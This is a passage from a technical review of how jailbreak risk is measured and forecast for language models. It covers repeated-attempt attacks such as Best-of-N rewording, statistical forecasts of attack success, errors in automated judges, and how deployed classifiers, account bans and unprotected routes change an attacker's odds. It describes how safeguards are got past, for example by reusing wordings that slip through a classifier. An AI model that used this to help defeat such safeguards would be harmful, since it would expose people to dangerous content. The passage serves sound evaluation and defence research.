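Another test changed the mix of queries, using only the mildest family of attacks for evaluation and the other families for deployment. This raised the original model's squared forecast error from 3.1 to 13.8. Training with the same mismatch again reduced the error by a factor of nearly 60, but required examples of the deployment attacks.

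Results on the toxic WildChat prompts were more modest. In the first attempts, the training damaged the models so badly that most of the replies examined consisted of asterisks. Gentler training left ordinary replies intact, reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3, and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

The largest model in the training experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the language-model risk scores all concerned a single token. Training also needs risk scores for deployment-sized sets of queries, so a developer who wants just one forecast would do better to use those scores directly. Training could be worthwhile for a developer who must make many later forecasts from small sets, provided that the new queries resemble the ones used in training.

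## Forecasting success after more attempts at the same goal

The Gumbel-tail method forecasts what happens as a model receives more queries. An attacker may instead have a single goal and keep trying until the model produces what they want. To forecast success in that case, a tester keeps the list of goals fixed, makes perhaps 100 attempts at each, and estimates the share of goals that would be achieved within 1,000 or 10,000 attempts each.

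### Up to 10,000 attempts per goal

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They made new random changes to a request's text for every attempt, while keeping it readable. They stopped when an answer passed the judge or after 10,000 attempts, and checked the accepted answers by hand.

Repeated attempts with varied wording achieved 89% of the goals on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. Only 0.6% of the requests to Sonnet succeeded when made once in the original wording, but 41% succeeded within 100 attempts with varied wording. Repeating the original wording was much less effective. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 varied attempts achieved 24% of the goals, 3.5 times as many as 500 attempts with the unchanged text.

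Hughes and colleagues also resent each successful prompt 100 times. In the detailed results, text prompts worked again 30% of the time on average, images 25% and audio 15%, though the paper's introduction gives an overall figure of about 20%. For text, the rate was 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They conclude that the method exploits randomness rather than finding reliable jailbreaks. But if a goal took hundreds of tries, a prompt that works 30% of the time is far more effective than the typical attempt, so the random changes must also have found some unusually effective wordings.

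The success rate rose along a smooth curve, close to a power law:

-log(ASR@N) = a × N^(-b),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. When ASR is close to 100%, the left side is almost equal to the share of goals that have not yet succeeded. Using curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues forecast the final success rates, at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points, and the forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final rates.

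Stopping at the first success may have contributed to this error. If the first success on a goal comes on attempt 20, the observed success rate is 5%, but a lucky early success makes the observed rate much too high. For a true rate of 1%, the average observed rate would be 4.7%. The curve would then start too high and look too flat, making the forecasts too low.

### Why the average follows a power law

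If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, the chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 - p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this exponential fall for individual goals in Hughes and colleagues' data, even though the average over the same goals followed a power law.

This happens because some goals are much harder than others. If p is the chance that a single attempt at a goal succeeds, then after N attempts almost all goals with p well above 1/N have had a success, and almost all goals with p well below 1/N have not. The share of goals with no success is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/N. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, exactly 1/(N + 1) of the goals have no success after N attempts, which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99.

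Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of p across goals is close to C × p^(b-1) near zero, for some positive constants C and b, then for large N

-log(ASR@N) ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(-b).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. They also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent b is possible only if the density has this form near zero. A smaller b means that more goals are nearly impossible, so progress is slower. Making ten times as many attempts leaves 10% of the remaining goals unachieved if b = 1, and 40% if b = 0.4.

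A test with n attempts per goal can't measure a probability far below 1/n, but it shows how many goals produced no successes. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution that matches both this number and the measured probabilities. In simulations with a known power law, their estimates of b had about a tenth of the relative error of estimates from a line fitted to the success curve. They used the distribution to estimate the slope of the curve, but did not forecast success beyond the number of attempts in the data. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method to such forecasts by averaging 1 - (1 - p)^k over the fitted distribution, where k is the number of attempts.

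### The SABER forecast

Feng and colleagues developed a forecasting method called SABER, which assumes that p follows a Beta distribution across goals. Its density is proportional to

p^(α-1) × (1 - p)^(β-1).

The average of p is α/(α + β). Near zero, the density is proportional to p^(α-1), so α plays the same role as b in the theorem. The share of goals without a success after N attempts is

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N - 1)/(α + β + N - 1).

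Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails if all the earlier ones failed. The factors move closer to 1 because the remaining goals are increasingly the hard ones. Written with gamma functions, the formula is

ASR@N = 1 - Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)],

and for large N it is approximately

ASR@N ≈ 1 - [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(-α).

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the success rate is 9.1% for one attempt, 73.6% for 100 (the approximation gives 73.2%) and 89.4% for 1,000. If every goal had the same 9.1% chance per attempt, over 99.9% of goals would succeed within 100 attempts. With the Beta distribution, reaching 95% takes about 6,600 attempts and reaching 99% about 370,000.

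*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same formula for repeated attempts at any kind of problem. It also shows that outcomes for the same problem are correlated because they share the same p. If p follows a Beta distribution, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem is 1/(α + β + 1), or about 0.19 in this example. A hundred attempts at one goal therefore provide much less information about the average goal than one attempt at each of 100 goals.

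Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows slowly when α is small, although they write at one point that it grows quickly. If α were 0.2 instead of 0.4, ten times as many attempts would leave 63% of the remaining goals unachieved instead of 40%.

To make a forecast, they estimate α and β from the number of successes for each goal. The version that usually worked best then starts from the measured success rate after n attempts and uses only α to extend it:

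forecast of ASR@N = 1 - (1 - ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

The tests of SABER used the same 159 goals with three kinds of attack, two target models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per goal to forecast ASR@1000, SABER had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The baseline assumes that each goal's true probability equals its observed success rate, so it predicts that a goal with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the detailed results support 1.66.

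The test was fairly easy in some respects. The forecasts were for only ten times as many attempts as the data covered, and the true success rate was above 98% in five of the 12 combinations. The largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. The difference is only six points, but the forecast overestimated the share of goals still unachieved by about half (17.5% instead of 11.4%). SABER's forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations.

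In the reversal that Feng and colleagues observed on GPT-4.1-mini, the attack that started behind achieved 93% of the goals within 1,000 attempts, and the other achieved 75%. Two Beta distributions can show the same pattern. An attack with α = 0.2 and β = 1 achieves 17% of the goals on the first attempt but only 77% within 1,000, by which point the attack with α = 0.4 and β = 4 has overtaken it.

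### The dispute over the curve's shape

With a Beta distribution, the exponent approaches α as N grows. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that it keeps rising. In this model, borrowed from the physics of glass, each request has a barrier E, and an attempt succeeds with an average probability of e^(-E). The barriers are normally distributed across requests, so the success probability p follows a log-normal distribution. Extremely small values of p are then rarer than under any Beta distribution, so the last goals are reached in fewer attempts.

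Biroli tested this on 400 harmful requests with up to 10,000 attempts each. In one experiment, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 within 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. On two small Qwen models, the log-normal model's forecasts from 100 variations of each request were off by a factor of about 1.2 for the share of goals remaining, while those from a Beta distribution fitted to the same variations were off by a factor of between 1.7 and 2. The main judge was unreliable, but the log-normal model also did better than the Beta distribution with a stricter judge.

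These forecasts saved no computation. Biroli sampled 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 answers per request, to forecast the result of 10,000 attempts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for forecasting from a small test. It also covers only small open-weight models.

The choice of distribution can change the forecast a great deal. With the average barrier and spread that Biroli estimated for Qwen2.5 7B, about 37% of the goals would remain unachieved after 100 attempts and 0.4% after 10,000. A power law with the same value and slope at 100 attempts would leave about 4% after 10,000. In a set of 400 goals, about two would remain in the first case and about 15 under the power law. A rising exponent would also explain why forecasts by Hughes and colleagues, and by Feng and colleagues, tended to be too low.

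Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose another shape. They find a power law when there is no attack or a weak one, but an additional exponential fall when the attack is strong relative to the model's safety training. The share of remaining goals is then proportional to

N^(-ν) × e^(-μN),

where ν and μ are constants. The exponential part appears if even the safest requests keep some minimum chance of a harmful answer, which is about μ when μ is small. With a minimum of 1%, the exponential factor is 0.37 after 100 attempts and 0.00005 after 1,000. Halder and colleagues observed this faster fall when they attacked Llama 3.2 3B, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law.

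Biroli attributes the late exponential fall to the limited number of goals in the test. Any finite list has a hardest goal, which determines the curve once nearly all the others have succeeded. That goal's chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues had given a similar explanation for Llama 3 8B, whose curve was steeper than a power law. Every goal succeeded within the available attempts, so there was no group of nearly impossible goals to slow the curve's fall.

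Testing longer lists of requests could distinguish between the two explanations. The exponential fall should begin after more attempts on longer lists if it comes from the length of the list, but after about the same number if every request has a minimum risk. Biroli found that the fall began later in larger subsets of the 400 requests. But that experiment used random changes to the input, while Halder and colleagues used text optimized to defeat safety training, so a minimum risk under optimized attacks remains possible.

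### Goals that never succeeded in testing

If 100 attempts at a goal all fail, its chance of success per attempt could still be 1%, one in a million or zero. The test can't distinguish between the last two, so a forecast for many more attempts depends on what the tester assumes about goals with no successes.

| Assumption | What it implies for goals with no successes | Long-run forecast |
|---|---|---|
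| Each goal keeps its observed success rate | They can never succeed | ASR stops rising |
| Beta distribution | All can succeed, but many may be extremely hard | ASR approaches 100% as a power law |
| Beta distribution plus some impossible goals | Some can succeed and others cannot | ASR levels off below 100% |
| Log-normal distribution | All can succeed, and fewer are extremely hard | ASR approaches 100% with a rising exponent |
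| Minimum risk for every goal | All have at least the minimum chance | The remaining share eventually falls exponentially |

If 100 attempts at a goal have all failed, the next attempt has an average success chance of 0.4% under the Beta distribution from the earlier example. The chance of at least one success in the next 900 attempts is about 60%. The baseline that Feng and colleagues used would put both chances at zero.

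The power law that Hughes and colleagues use approaches 100% success as attempts increase, for any positive values of a and b. A good fit over 10,000 attempts therefore can't show that their method would eventually work for every request, which they suggest is possible.

Allowing for impossible goals doesn't guarantee a good fit either. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 goals on models protected by a published defence. They fitted a Beta distribution with an added share of goals that could never succeed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted distribution gave a success rate of 55% after 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 67%. They drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts because the distribution did not match even the data it was fitted to. SABER's preferred formula would hide this problem because it always starts from the measured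 rate.

### Attempts that only look different

If a tester has already stored M answers for a goal, there is an exact way to calculate the success rate for any smaller number of attempts. Let k be the number of successes among the M answers. The chance that a random selection of N answers includes at least one success is

1 - C(M - k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N answers from M. Zhang and colleagues average this over all goals. With two successes in 100 answers, the chance for ten attempts is 19.1%. Putting the observed rate of 2% into the ordinary formula for repeated attempts gives 18.3%.

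The calculation describes an attacker's chances only if the stored answers come from attempts that differ. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their attempts did not. One attack always converted a request into the same text, and the target model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the attack's 100 attempts were one attempt repeated, apart from small numerical differences in the software that ran the model. Each answer looked normal on its own, so reading the answers would not have revealed the error. The researchers raised the temperature to 1 and repeated the experiments.

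The recommended measure is the number of different answers to each goal divided by the number of attempts. After the correction, its typical value was between 0.97 and 1 in the main experiments. A low value can also have a harmless cause, such as a filter that sends the same refusal every time it blocks a query.

Trying 100 different versions of a request can be worth far fewer than 100 independent attempts, because changes to the text help an attacker only if they affect the filter's decision. Zhang and colleagues compared two methods of producing about 100 versions of each request. The first method got at least one version past one filter for 93 of 100 goals, and past a second filter for 53. The second method did so for 67 goals with the first filter and 86 with the second.

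*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that the formula for independent attempts may not apply to attacks that adapt. If an attacker learns from each refusal and improves the next query, the chance of success rises with each attempt, and a forecast based on the early attempts will be too low.

Adaptive attacks matter more for newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that about 50,000 attempts on each model used non-adaptive rewordings, and only 0.17% succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Attacks that revised their queries after each reply were the most effective on both models. These low rates are also per attempt, not per goal. If every goal had a 0.04% chance of success per attempt, attacks would succeed on 98% of goals within 10,000 independent attempts, but if the successes came from only a few goals, attacks on most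 of the others might never succeed.

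## Audits of the judge: what is counted as success

In the red-team study of Fable 5, roughly 20 out of 50,000 non-adaptive attempts succeeded, or about 0.04%. A judge that wrongly accepted one harmless answer in 2,500 would produce the same count even if every attempt had failed, so when successes are this rare, the judge's errors can affect the result more than the model's behavior does.

### How a judge's errors change the estimate

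Two error rates describe a judge that labels each answer as a success or a failure. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it accepts as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly accepts. If a query's elicitation probability is p, the measured rate is on average

TPR × p + FPR × (1 - p).

Suppose p is 0.1%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 0.5%. The measured rate is then 0.09% + 0.50%, or about 0.6%, which is six times the true probability. Only about 15% of the accepted answers are harmful. The same judge underestimates common behaviours. If p is 50%, the measured rate is about 45%. The two errors cancel when p is about 4.8%, so this judge overestimates the probability of any rarer behaviour.

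Repeated attempts make false positives more damaging. This judge has a false positive rate of 0.5%, so it would label at least one of 100 harmless answers a success 39% of the time (1 - 0.995^100). A model that never gave a harmful answer could therefore have a measured ASR@100 of 39%.

That calculation assumes the judge is equally likely to make a mistake on any harmless answer. Its mistakes might instead be concentrated in a few queries. If it wrongly accepts half of the answers to 1% of the queries and none of the answers to the rest, the FPR is still 0.5%, but only about 1% of the queries show a false success. This distorts the estimate of worst-query risk more, because those queries may have the highest measured probabilities. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries would contain about ten of them, enough to determine the whole line in a Gumbel-tail forecast.

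### How far judges disagree

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attack methods on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. The first judge was a rule that counted an answer as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. (The keyword test of Jones and colleagues instead looks for a dangerous term.) The second was a classifier trained on human preferences, which gave each answer a risk score. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which followed the StrongREJECT scoring instructions.

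| Test | Refusal-phrase rule | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation-based attacks | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional-scenario attack | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion attack | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Unchanged requests, 100 answers each (Llama 2 7B only) | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The translation-based attacks ranked first under the refusal-phrase rule and last under the StrongREJECT instructions. For one model, the researchers looked at the 50 answers that a scoring model had picked as most promising. Of these, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal phrase but were useless to an attacker.

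The classifier was much stricter than Qwen3-30B on the fictional-scenario attack and much more lenient on translation, so no single conversion factor could make their results comparable. Qwen3-30B also wrote the queries for the persuasion attack, which had the highest average success rate when Qwen3-30B was the judge. The researchers warn that using the same model to write queries and judge responses may affect the results.

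The bottom row involves no jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of the three judges counted a success on Llama 2 7B. With 100 answers per request at temperature 0.8, the refusal-phrase rule counted a success for every request and Qwen3-30B for half of them. A person who read the answers informally, using personal judgement instead of written criteria, put the share at about 42% (21 of the 50 requests).

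Nobody measured Qwen3-30B's error rates on these answers. The description of the experiment doesn't make clear whether Qwen3-30B scored all 100 answers to each request or only the one that the scoring model had picked. If it scored all 100, a false-positive rate of only 0.7% would be enough to produce the 50% figure without any harmful answers. This is unlikely, since the reading by hand largely agreed with Qwen3-30B about the requests it had counted as successes. The true figure could also be higher than 50%.

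### Comparing judges with people

Souly and colleagues compared nine judges with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, a refusal-phrase rule scored answers 0.48 too high, StrongREJECT with written instructions scored them 0.01 too high, and OpenAI's moderation filter scored them 0.16 too low. Such filters check for harmful or offensive content, so they can miss dangerous instructions written in neutral language.

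The refusal-phrase rule also ranked the attack methods badly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of -0.39 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and -1 the reverse. The fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT reached 0.90. A judge can make many mistakes and still have an average error near zero, because scores that are too high can offset scores that are too low.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. Five ran on the same language model, so differences among them came from their procedures. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate. Its false-positive rates were 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second on both sets.

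Accuracy can be a misleading measure when successes are uncommon. People had labelled 73 of the 330 answers in one set as successes, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 78% of the time. A judge from the test suite JailbreakBench, which asks a model for a single overall verdict, was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the answers it accepted were successes. These figures imply that it accepted about 30 of the 257 failures, a false-positive rate of almost 12%. If only 1% of answers were successes, a judge with these error rates would report a success rate of about 12%.

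The false-positive rate also depends heavily on which answers are being judged. StrongREJECT's scores on the same 330 answers imply a rate of about 6%. For Olmo-3-7B's answers in the experiment by Angell and colleagues, the rate for another version of StrongREJECT cannot have been much above one in 50,000. Olmo refused almost everything, and a plain refusal is easy to recognize, whereas the 330 answers included no refusals. A tester who uses an error rate from a published comparison could therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands.

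Human labels are uncertain too. For the other set, Mu reports an agreement score of 0.82 among three annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may therefore reflect doubtful labels.

### When errors differ between models

Using the same judge for two models does not guarantee a fair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models answer harmfully half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. But it counts 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones from the first model as successes, compared with 90% and 30% from the second. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%.

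They also cite a jailbreak study in which such differences were large. Both a rule and a GPT-4 judge often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

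Attack methods can cause similar problems. Some add strings of meaningless characters to a query, which may make the target give confused answers that a judge wrongly accepts. In one experiment, a classifier accepted answers that consisted only of an end-of-text marker, until the researchers filtered them out.

### Harmless requests in harmful test sets

Even a perfect judge of compliance would give misleading results if the requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests from the comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which were supposed to violate companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, a single answer counted as a success for 31% to 52% of the requests, depending on the model. In some categories, the rate was 80% or more. One request in the adult-content category asked for tips on using dating apps.

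One audit compared the ten requests about political activities with the policy that OpenAI probably had at the time. The audit judged that answering would clearly have broken the policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several asked whether the model could help with a campaign, without giving it a task. The jailbreak comparison had cited success rates above 80% in this category as evidence that the policy was easy to circumvent.

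Chouldechova and colleagues used these same 160 requests when they reached 83% by plain resampling, close to the best jailbreak's 88%, so some of the successes in both figures must be harmless answers. Requests that can be answered harmlessly succeed with or without a jailbreak, which makes the two methods look more alike than they may be for dangerous requests.

The definition of success also includes a rule for combining attempts. In the comparison that gave one method 392 answers per goal and the other a single answer, the second method ran 500 optimization steps for each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the experimenters could have tested 392 of the intermediate queries from those steps, giving both methods the same number of tries.

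### Not refusing, being specific and being correct

A refusal-phrase rule asks only whether the model declined. StrongREJECT also rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the score is

(1 - r) × (s + c - 2) / 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is the rating for specificity and c the rating for convincingness. An answer with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625. It would count as a success in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, where the threshold was 0.5, but not under the threshold of 0.75 that Angell and colleagues used.

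A convincing answer can still be wrong, and a judge without expert knowledge may not notice. Souly and colleagues found signs that jailbreaks make answers worse. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that any change in its scores would reflect the quality of its answers rather than refusals. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to lower Dolphin's scores, as well as GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions.

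Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured correctness directly. They made models refuse harmless questions about biology or mathematics, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and checked the answers against the known solutions. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost, counting only questions it did not refuse:

(original accuracy - accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

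On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B originally got 94% of the questions right. One attack, which uses another model to rewrite the query, had a tax of 91%, which implies an accuracy of about 8%. Other attacks had almost no tax. The rewriting may have removed information needed to solve some problems, so the target model may not account for the whole loss.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack got an answer and how accurate the answers were, so ranking attacks by ASR can be misleading. For example, an attack that gets an answer 90% of the time, with 10% of those answers correct, yields a correct answer in 9% of attempts. An attack that gets an answer 20% of the time, with 90% of those correct, yields a correct answer in 18% of attempts.

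Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models with harmless biology and other science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. Under the strongest automated attack, Opus 4.6 lost 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

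This seems to contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who found that the tax was about as high for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as for smaller ones. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. In the newer study, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the text with a code, which a more capable model is better at decoding. Greater capability helps the target model less when another model has garbled the query.

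Several choices in the newer study affect the size of the loss. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and set of questions, and reported the best result. An attacker without the correct answers could not identify the best way as easily. Multiple-choice questions also limit the measurable loss, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. The loss was larger for questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test of a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Writing a complete dangerous procedure may resemble that task more than choosing an option does, but nobody has measured the loss on real dangerous requests.

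### Three definitions of failure

Broadwater's *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* shows how much a forecast can change with the definition of failure, even when the answers and the judge stay the same. Broadwater sampled 100 answers to each of 90 prompts from two models at temperature 0. A judge model labelled every answer as safe, harmful, lacking a clear refusal, or incoherent. The table gives the projected number of failures in 100,000 queries like those 90 prompts.

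| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Any of these or incoherent text | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma is riskier than GPT-OSS under all three definitions, but the factor ranges from 2.5 to 11. The projection for Gemma more than triples when answers without a clear refusal count as failures. For GPT-OSS, incoherent text makes the largest difference.

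Under the judge's instructions, if a prompt had a harmful purpose, an ethical or academic discussion without an explicit refusal counted as a failure. Some of Gemma's extra failures may therefore be answers that changed the subject without helping anyone. The only reported check of the judge was a reading of 100 random answers of the 72,620, with no error rates. At GPT-OSS's rate of 1.3%, a sample of 100 of its answers would contain about one with harmful content.

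The definition also affects what a tester concludes about temperature. GPT-OSS's overall failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Harmful answers and missing refusals together made up only 1.7% at temperature 0, so most of the improvement must have come from fewer incoherent answers, which made the model more reliable but not necessarily safer.

Chouldechova and colleagues found the nearly flat average for Llama 2 with the 13-billion-parameter version. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the average rose more clearly with temperature. At very high temperatures, answers are also more likely to be incoherent, and a weak judge may accept incoherent answers as successes. A rise in the measured rate can therefore come from the model, the judge or both.

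### Corrections and their limits

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, solving the earlier formula for p removes their average effect:

p = (measured rate - FPR) / (TPR - FPR).

In the opening example, the correction gives (0.59% - 0.5%) / (90% - 0.5%), or about 0.1%, which is the true value. The error rates have to come from a sample of human-labelled answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this correction and provides margins of error that account for uncertainty in both the test and the labelled sample.

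For rare behaviours, the labelled sample has to be very large. Among 1,000 harmless answers, a judge with an FPR of 0.5% makes five mistakes on average, but it could easily make three or seven. Three mistakes would give a corrected estimate of about 0.3%, three times the true probability, and seven would give a negative estimate. Reducing the standard error from this source to half the true probability would take about 25,000 labelled harmless answers. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, running the judge on more unlabelled answers wouldn't help, because the judge's error rates would still be uncertain.

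Reading only the answers that the judge accepts takes less work. In the example, the judge would accept about 59 of 10,000 answers, and a reader would find about nine harmful ones among them. This removes the false positives but does not recover the harmful answers that the judge missed, on average one in ten. Finding those would mean searching almost 10,000 rejected answers. Missing 10% of harmful answers causes a small error compared with a sixfold overestimate, but the error would be larger if the judge missed a whole type of harmful answer.

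Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target model and attack method. This would reveal the unequal errors that can reverse a ranking, but it requires many labels. Eight attacks on three models make 24 combinations, so labelling 100 harmless answers for each takes 2,400 labels. Even if the judge made no false positives on the 100 answers for one combination, its false-positive rate there could still be up to 3%. A check of this size can detect large differences between attacks, but it can't support an estimate of one in 1,000.

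Labels are also useful only if the labelled answers resemble the ones in the test. A new model may refuse in an unfamiliar style, and a new attack may produce kinds of answers missing from the labelled sample. A new judge model also requires a new check, even if the scoring instructions stay the same.

Correcting the estimate with human labels cannot fix a poor definition of success or a test set of harmless requests. The correction is also limited by the annotators' expertise. Most can tell whether an answer is detailed, but not whether a chemical procedure would work. If they label answers as successes because they are detailed, the corrected estimate will be the probability of a detailed answer, and labeling more answers will not change that.

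## Tests of systems in service: safeguards, cost per attempt and who is asking

Most of the estimates so far are for a model on its own, where a failed attempt has no consequences. Companies that sell access to a model add protections around it. In a Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic lists its protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty and rapid response. Some of these lower the chance that a single query gets a dangerous answer, and others limit how often an attacker can try.

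The same model can also be released with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and organizations working in them can apply for access. A query on either subject may therefore have a different elicitation probability in each product.

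### From the model's answer to the user's screen

An input classifier checks the query, and an output classifier checks the answer. If a product has both, a dangerous answer reaches the user with probability

P(query passes) × P(model complies, if the query passes) × P(answer passes, if the model complies).

Measuring the pass rate at each stage separately and multiplying the rates can greatly underestimate an attacker's chance of success, because a query that looks harmless to a classifier may look harmless to the model too. Suppose that, measured separately, the first classifier passes 5% of an attacker's queries, the model complies with 1% of all queries, and the second classifier passes 10% of the resulting answers. Multiplying these rates gives one dangerous answer in 20,000 attempts. But if the model complies with 30% of the queries that pass the first classifier, the attacker succeeds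 about once in 670 attempts.

A classifier's block rate is an average over queries. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing, an attacker would probably get through within 100 attempts. But if the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, the 1% that pass are particular wordings, and an attacker who finds one can reuse it until Anthropic updates the classifier.

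According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, most interfaces pass flagged queries to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which can still answer them. The classifiers flagged Anthropic's tests of hacking ability so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. For a flagged query, the relevant elicitation probability is therefore that of Opus 4.8.

Even the system prompt makes a large difference. Anthropic sent clearly harmful requests in seven languages to several models, once without a system prompt and once with the one used on Claude.ai. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

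| Model | No system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest rate of the four without a system prompt, but almost the lowest on Claude.ai. Neither column includes the real-time checks and monitoring that Anthropic adds in production. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the answers graded as harmful did discourage drug use but also included practical details.

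Safeguards protect only the routes they run on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers against biological weapons did not cover those chats until April 2026, although Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025. Suppose classifiers reduce an attacker's chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.001%, but 1% of attempts go through a route without them. The average chance is then about 0.011%, 11 times the chance measured by testing only the protected route. An attacker who knew about the unprotected route and used only that route would have a 1% chance per attempt.

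### What a ban does to repeated attempts

The formula for independent attempts, 1 - (1 - p)^N, assumes that an attacker can fail any number of times and carry on. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that the provider closes the account after 5% of failures. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- success, with a probability of 1%
- failure and a ban, with a probability of 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95%
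- failure without a ban, with a probability of 94.05%

Only the third outcome allows another attempt. Sooner or later one of the other two occurs, and the chance that it is a success is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495) = 16.8%.

With a chance p of success and a chance b of a ban after each failure, the eventual chance of success is

p / [p + (1 - p) × b].

Without bans, the attacker would have a 63% chance of success after 100 attempts and almost 100% after 1,000. With bans, persisting beyond the first few dozen attempts barely raises the chance. The exact rule for bans matters less than the number of failures it allows. If the provider closed every account at its twentieth failure, the chance of success would be 18%.

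Bans reduce an attacker's chance of success most when harmful answers are very rare. If the chance of a harmful answer per attempt (p) is much smaller than the chance of a ban (b), the eventual chance of success is about p/b, so a 5% ban rate gives an attacker the equivalent of about 20 attempts. For a query that works once in 10,000 tries, the eventual chance is 0.2%. An attacker with a single account would fail on most of the requests that produced a harmful answer only after thousands of samples in the experiment by Angell and colleagues.

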